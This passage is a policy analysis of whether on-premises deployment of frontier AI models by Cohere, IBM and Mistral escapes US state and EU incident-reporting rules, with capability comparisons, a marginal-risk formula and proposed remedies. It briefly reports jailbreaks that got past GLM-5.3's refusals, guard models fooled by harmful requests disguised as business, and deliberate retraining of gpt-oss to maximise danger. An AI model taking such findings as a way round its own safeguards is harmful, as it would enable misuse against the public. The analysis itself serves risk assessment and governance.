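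New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds and definition of deployment as California's law. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would cover a copy on a Manhattan bank's servers. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years.

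| Rules | Deadline for an incident report | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to ignore a credible warning from a customer, but it doesn't require the developer to look for warnings. The law also still lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm.

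Many incidents in private deployments would fall outside both laws. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime. In the earlier phishing example, the bank employee was directing the model and probably caused much less damage than the threshold.

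Theft of weights is reportable on its own only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU code, by contrast, a developer would have to report the theft within five days of learning of it, even if nobody had yet used the stolen copy.

IBM has far more than $500 million in revenue, but its Granite models are probably too small to count. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. An 8-billion-parameter model would reach the legal threshold after this many tokens:

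10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹) = about 2 × 10¹⁵

That is 2,000 trillion tokens, far more than developers are known to use. The calculation leaves out some later training, which also counts under the law but is unlikely to make up the difference.

Cohere's reported recurring revenue for 2025 was about $240 million, so it probably isn't a large developer under these laws in 2026. It could become one as it grows, if it has also trained a frontier model. It is unclear whether Mistral meets either the computing or the revenue threshold. If either company has passed the computing threshold but not the revenue one, it has to report critical incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers. Those fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York.

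These laws matter more for companies such as Google and Anthropic if they deliver their strongest models to customers' sites. Even then, the laws would add little oversight of Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Both states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

California's legislators recognised that their thresholds might become too narrow, because models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

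### What the law asks of the customer

EU law calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. A deployer's duties depend mainly on what it uses the system for. 高 reports that since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to tell people when they use AI to read emotions or sort people by biometric traits. They must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. A bank that uses a private model to summarise contracts would rarely have to do any of this.

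The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents. A company that used a private Cohere model to rank CVs would then have the kind of records an investigator needs. However, the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

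Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of the date on which it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. Because a customer's knowledge can start the 15-day period, the provider has a stronger reason to insist that customers report promptly than it does under the EU code's deadlines.

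The provider of a high-risk system may not be the company that trained the model. A bank that built its own hiring tool around a Cohere model would probably be both provider and deployer, and would have to report to the authorities itself. The European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidelines that Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it wouldn't apply merely because an employee used a contract-summary tool to write malware.

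National authorities will do much of the enforcement against deployers, and many were slow to prepare. Only eight member states had given the Commission their market surveillance contact points by March 2026, according to 高. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so regulators would learn little through it about some of the air-gapped sites that developers find hardest to monitor.

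The California and New York laws place their safety duties on developers. A customer that fine-tunes a model wouldn't become a frontier developer unless it used an enormous amount of computing power itself. Neither law requires the customer to keep logs or tell the developer about misuse. But members of the public can report critical safety incidents to both states, so an employee who thought a private model had contributed to a disaster could report it even if the employer and the developer stayed silent.

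## Does customer-controlled deployment leave a gap in catastrophic-risk commitments?

Customer-controlled deployment leaves a gap in what Cohere, IBM and Mistral have promised. None of them has published a level of capability at which it would refuse to put a model on a customer's servers, and none would necessarily find out if a customer misused one. For now the gap probably adds very little catastrophic risk, because most of these companies' models are far weaker than the best models available, and anyone can download the strongest ones these companies make. The gap would matter much more for a closed model that was well ahead of open-weight models at hacking or biology.

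### The case for a gap

The argument has four premises:

1. One customer, or one person working for a customer, could cause a catastrophe if a model gave them enough help.
2. The safeguards a developer would use to catch that person need access to the running model.
3. Contracts don't give the developer that access.
4. No published threshold says when a model is too dangerous to hand over.

If all four are true, a developer could follow all its published rules and still deliver a model that helps someone build a weapon, without ever learning that this happened.

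One case supports the premise about a single insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before a court could test the evidence. A developer would probably regard an army laboratory as one of its safer customers. A hacker needs even fewer resources. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users.

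The premise about access is only partly true because some safeguards stay with the model and customers can monitor their own staff. But customers' controls are weakest against the worst misuse. Guard models misjudged nearly all the harmful requests that Young disguised as company business, and none of these controls helps if the customer itself is malicious.

The premise about contracts is true of the standard terms. Cohere's right to audit some customers comes closest to an exception, but Cohere would need a reason to audit them.

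The premise about thresholds is true of Cohere, IBM and Mistral but less so of OpenAI, whose framework requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability. Even the frameworks with thresholds tend to be vague about how much risk is too much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI found that companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. They scored all twelve frameworks they examined below 25% on this point.

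### Would an employee use the company's model?

Cohere replies that malicious use is "low in enterprise contexts" because businesses supervise their staff. A better argument for the same conclusion is that an employee planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a model that may record each prompt beside their name, and could use a downloaded model at home instead. Running the largest models would require renting powerful computers, but Lee's costs suggest that this isn't a great obstacle.

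This argument works only while the model available at home is about as good as the one at work. If the company's model were much better at finding security flaws, a criminal might accept the risk of using it. Some jobs also provide cover, since a virologist or a professional security tester can routinely ask alarming questions without surprising anyone.

Vetting helps too, but it mainly protects against dangerous customers and does less to protect against people a respectable customer might hire later. How far a developer can rely on its customers to behave well therefore depends a lot on how capable its model is compared with the free alternatives.

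### How far do these models trail the frontier?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. Its *Mistral* page gives Mistral's new flagship, Large 4, a score of 26 and Medium 3.5 a score of 5. The *Command A+* page gives Cohere's model a 6, compared with a median of 23 for large open-weight models. IBM's Granite 4.1 has no comparable score, but its 8-billion-parameter version is far smaller than the 218-billion-parameter Command A+, so a score much higher than Command A+'s would be surprising.

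| Model | Can anyone download it? | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | 26 on the Intelligence Index | 23, the median for large open-weight models |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents | 40% for GLM-5.3; 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | 5 on the Intelligence Index | 26 for Large 4 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | No | 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
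| Cohere Command A+ | Yes | 6 on the Intelligence Index | 23, the median for large open-weight models |
| IBM Granite 4.1 8B | Yes | No comparable score | None |

Cohere and IBM can therefore say with some confidence that their models trail the frontier. Mistral can too, but Large 4 is among the best models that anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calling it "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding".

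Mistral's figures don't quite support the claim about cybersecurity. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, behind two other open-weight models at 56% and 57%. The index is also a poor guide to danger, because it measures how well a model finds, confirms and repairs flaws in code, which is largely a defender's job. GLM-5.3 scored 36% on it, yet in September the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Nobody seems to have published a test of how well Large 4 carries out complete attacks.

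Tests of other open-weight models show how far they trail closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry finds that the best open-weight model he examined, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

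AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has held roughly steady since then. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks, although neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

A model can be less capable than frontier models and still be dangerous. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability, and five months later anyone could download a similar model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, describes researchers who increasingly worry about cheaper models below the frontier.

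Frontier models have since become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, a model with this ability could be available for anyone to download by about mid-2027. Mistral, which is trying to lead in open-weight models, might build one itself.

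### What is known about biology?

Misjudging biological risk could kill the most people, and it is also the risk with the least public evidence. No published results appear to compare current Cohere, IBM or Mistral models with the best closed and open-weight models on help with biological weapons. General test scores are weak evidence. When Command A+ came out in May, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored relatively low on knowledge but was the least likely to hallucinate. A model with limited knowledge is probably less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but a knowledge test can't establish that.

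*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a more relevant experiment, which OpenAI ran in 2025 on its open-weight model gpt-oss. Researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biology.

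The experiment is now 16 months old, and today's best open-weight models are much stronger than gpt-oss. There is also no reason to assume that the gap of about half a year in hacking applies to biology.

### Does it matter if the weights are already public?

The strongest defence of all three companies is that their privately deployed models add little marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. A bank's private copy of Large 4 gives a criminal on its staff almost nothing they couldn't download. Artificial Analysis marks every Mistral model on its list as open except the preview version of Large 4, which Mistral replaced in October. Cohere released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, the licence IBM also uses for Granite.

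This is a good defence of private deployment, but it doesn't justify publishing the weights. Private copies of Large 4 add little risk because Mistral had already made the weights public. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", the way the US government did with two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks in June. For the same reason, Mistral couldn't recall Large 4 if it turned out to be dangerous.

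Mistral cites Large 4's refusals as a protection. In Mistral's tests, the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model measured. But Z.AI's GLM-5.3 refused 87% in the same comparison, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. A high refusal rate on standard test prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse someone who uses such techniques. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and reports that its own safeguarded models resisted the same attacks.

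Developers sometimes let customers run a model on their own machines without making its weights public, as Mistral did with Medium 3 in May 2025 (Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*). The added risk in that case was probably small, because a closed model adds serious risk only if it can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page gives the model 133 points, while open-weight models that Meta and Alibaba released in April 2025 both have 132. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 this autumn, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

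Customers can also turn a public model into a more capable private one. A drug company might fine-tune Command A+ on unpublished research about viruses, giving a dishonest chemist there help that nobody outside could download. The chemist might already be able to read the research, in which case the model would help only by explaining or combining it. But Cohere would have no way to test the fine-tuned model.

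A deeper problem with marginal risk is that each release can change the standard for the next. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Mistral is near the front of open-weight development, so its own releases help set the standard.

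### A rough estimate of the added risk

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together:

added risk per year = deployments × chance of a malicious user × chance of going undetected × extra help

"Malicious user" here means someone who seriously attempts a catastrophe. "Extra help" is the increase in that person's chance of success compared with using the best open-weight model.

Suppose a developer has 200 private deployments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of such a user. That would mean one attempt somewhere about every five years, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose also that 80% of attempts go undetected, and that the model raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points:

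200 × 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,250 per year

All of these numbers are illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Factor | Low value | Added risk | High value | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 50 | 1 in 25,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Chance of a malicious user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 625 |
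| Chance of going undetected | 40% | 1 in 12,500 | 100% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Extra help | None | None | 5 percentage points | 1 in 125 |

Whether customer-controlled deployment leaves a gap depends on how much more the model could help someone cause a catastrophe than models anyone can already download. If it offers no more help, it adds no risk, regardless of how many copies the developer sells or how poorly customers monitor them. A model far ahead of the downloadable ones could pose too much risk even if only a few careful customers run it.

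Private deployment affects detection most directly, but detection matters less than one might expect. If the developer hosted the model instead and only 20% of attempts went undetected, the risk with extra help of 5 points would fall from 1 in 125 to 1 in 500. That improvement is worthwhile, but a model that dangerous would still be alarming on the developer's own servers.

A 1 in 6,250 annual chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people amounts to an average of 160 deaths a year. The difference between zero extra help and nearly zero therefore matters a lot, and no public test of these companies' models in biology is precise enough to detect it. It is reasonable to assume that a private copy of a model whose weights are public gives no extra help, unless the customer has made it more capable. For a closed model, somebody has to measure the extra help.

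The formula also leaves things out. A hostile government that bought a copy would certainly contain people willing to misuse it, so an average across customers would be misleading. A thief could take the weights where no one could monitor their use. The factors also affect each other, since a more capable model would attract more people who want to misuse it.

By this reasoning, the most worrying private deployments are those of closed models near the frontier. Anthropic can't monitor Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude models have been well ahead of open-weight ones at hacking. The Pentagon has its own security checks, and it already has plenty of hackers, so Claude would give it less extra help. A commercial customer with the same model and fewer checks would be a greater concern.

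### How outsiders score the safety frameworks

Two groups have graded developers' safety commitments, and both put one of the three companies last. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They divided the criteria equally among identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% for a subject the framework didn't mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and two others reviewed them.

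The median score for the twelve frameworks was 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and Cohere's lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. But a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 51%, so Cohere could improve a great deal by borrowing from other companies' frameworks.

Cohere did get the highest mark of all, 75%, for prioritising risks by severity and probability, which its framework does for harms such as discrimination and malware. That criterion counts for only 0.6% of the total, so it added less than half a percentage point to Cohere's score.

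For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover safety tests, whistleblower protection and military use as well as safety frameworks. Mistral came last with an F (0.33 out of 4.3), and Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). Reviewers recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and criticised its leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

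Mistral wasn't among the five companies that answered the institute's survey, so the experts may not have known about some of its internal practices. The evidence also stops on 3 June, four months before Mistral announced Large 4.

Neither study compares Cohere, IBM and Mistral with each other, because Stelling and colleagues had no IBM or Mistral framework to score and the institute didn't grade Cohere or IBM. Stelling and colleagues also judged companies' written frameworks without testing whether they work. They count monitoring and filters as ways to reduce risk, so a company could earn credit for safeguards that no longer apply once it delivers a model to a customer.

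More importantly, neither study estimates how much harm a company's models could do. The grades are better evidence of how a company would handle a dangerous model than of whether it has one. Mistral's F may be a fair grade for its commitments, but a company with poor policies and a weak model could still pose less catastrophic risk than one with better policies and a model that can break into well-defended networks.

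### A capability limit, better tests or compulsory reports?

A **capability limit** would address the factor that matters most. The developer would state in advance which abilities make a model too dangerous to deliver to customers' servers, or which would require a remote lock. The developer wouldn't have to trust its customers or see their prompts. In the example with 5 points of extra help, limiting that help to 0.1 points would make the added risk 50 times smaller.

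The limit would also have to cover open-weight release. Otherwise a developer could avoid it by publishing the model's weights, which would be worse for safety than selling copies to a hundred banks.

If the limit rises with the best open-weight model, it will permit a little more danger each year, but if it stays fixed, it could eventually forbid a hospital from installing a model no more dangerous than ones already on the internet. A fixed limit for biology and a moving one for hacking might be a reasonable compromise, because defenders also benefit from models that find security flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how much risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems, so setting any limit would involve a good deal of judgement.

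A developer could also host a new closed model for about six months before delivering copies to customers. Open-weight models have been catching up on hacking within about that time, so the delay would remove most of the marginal risk of cyberattacks. Customers would always be about six months behind. Many would accept that for summarising contracts, but a company defending itself against attackers with newer models might not.

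Companies can also abandon their limits. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a dangerous level. A limit in a contract or a law would be harder for a company to drop than one on its website.

**Stronger tests before release** would show the developer whether a model had reached the limit. OpenAI's deliberate retraining of gpt-oss is a good example to follow, because private customers can modify their copies too. Testers would need to compare the retrained model with the best open-weight models to estimate directly how much extra help it gives. Governments can take part in testing before the weights are released. British and American testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the release of the weights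 that Moonshot AI had announced for the end of that month.

Mistral's release of Large 4 shows how such testing can miss later changes to a model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities before it published the weights. During those weeks, Mistral kept training the model, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the preview examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released. A better rule would require testers to examine the final version, and the developer to test again after any substantial training.

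**Mandatory customer reporting** would be the cheapest of these remedies but the least useful against a catastrophe. If it cut the share of attempts that go undetected from 80% to 70% in the example with 5 points of extra help, the risk would fall from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 143. Reports may also come too late, and a malicious customer wouldn't send any.

Reporting would do more for everyday safety. If three hospitals told Cohere about the same failure, Cohere could warn the rest. Regular reports would also show how often insiders misuse private models, which nobody currently knows. A developer could start with this remedy now, but it shouldn't use the reports to justify delivering a model that its tests had found too dangerous.
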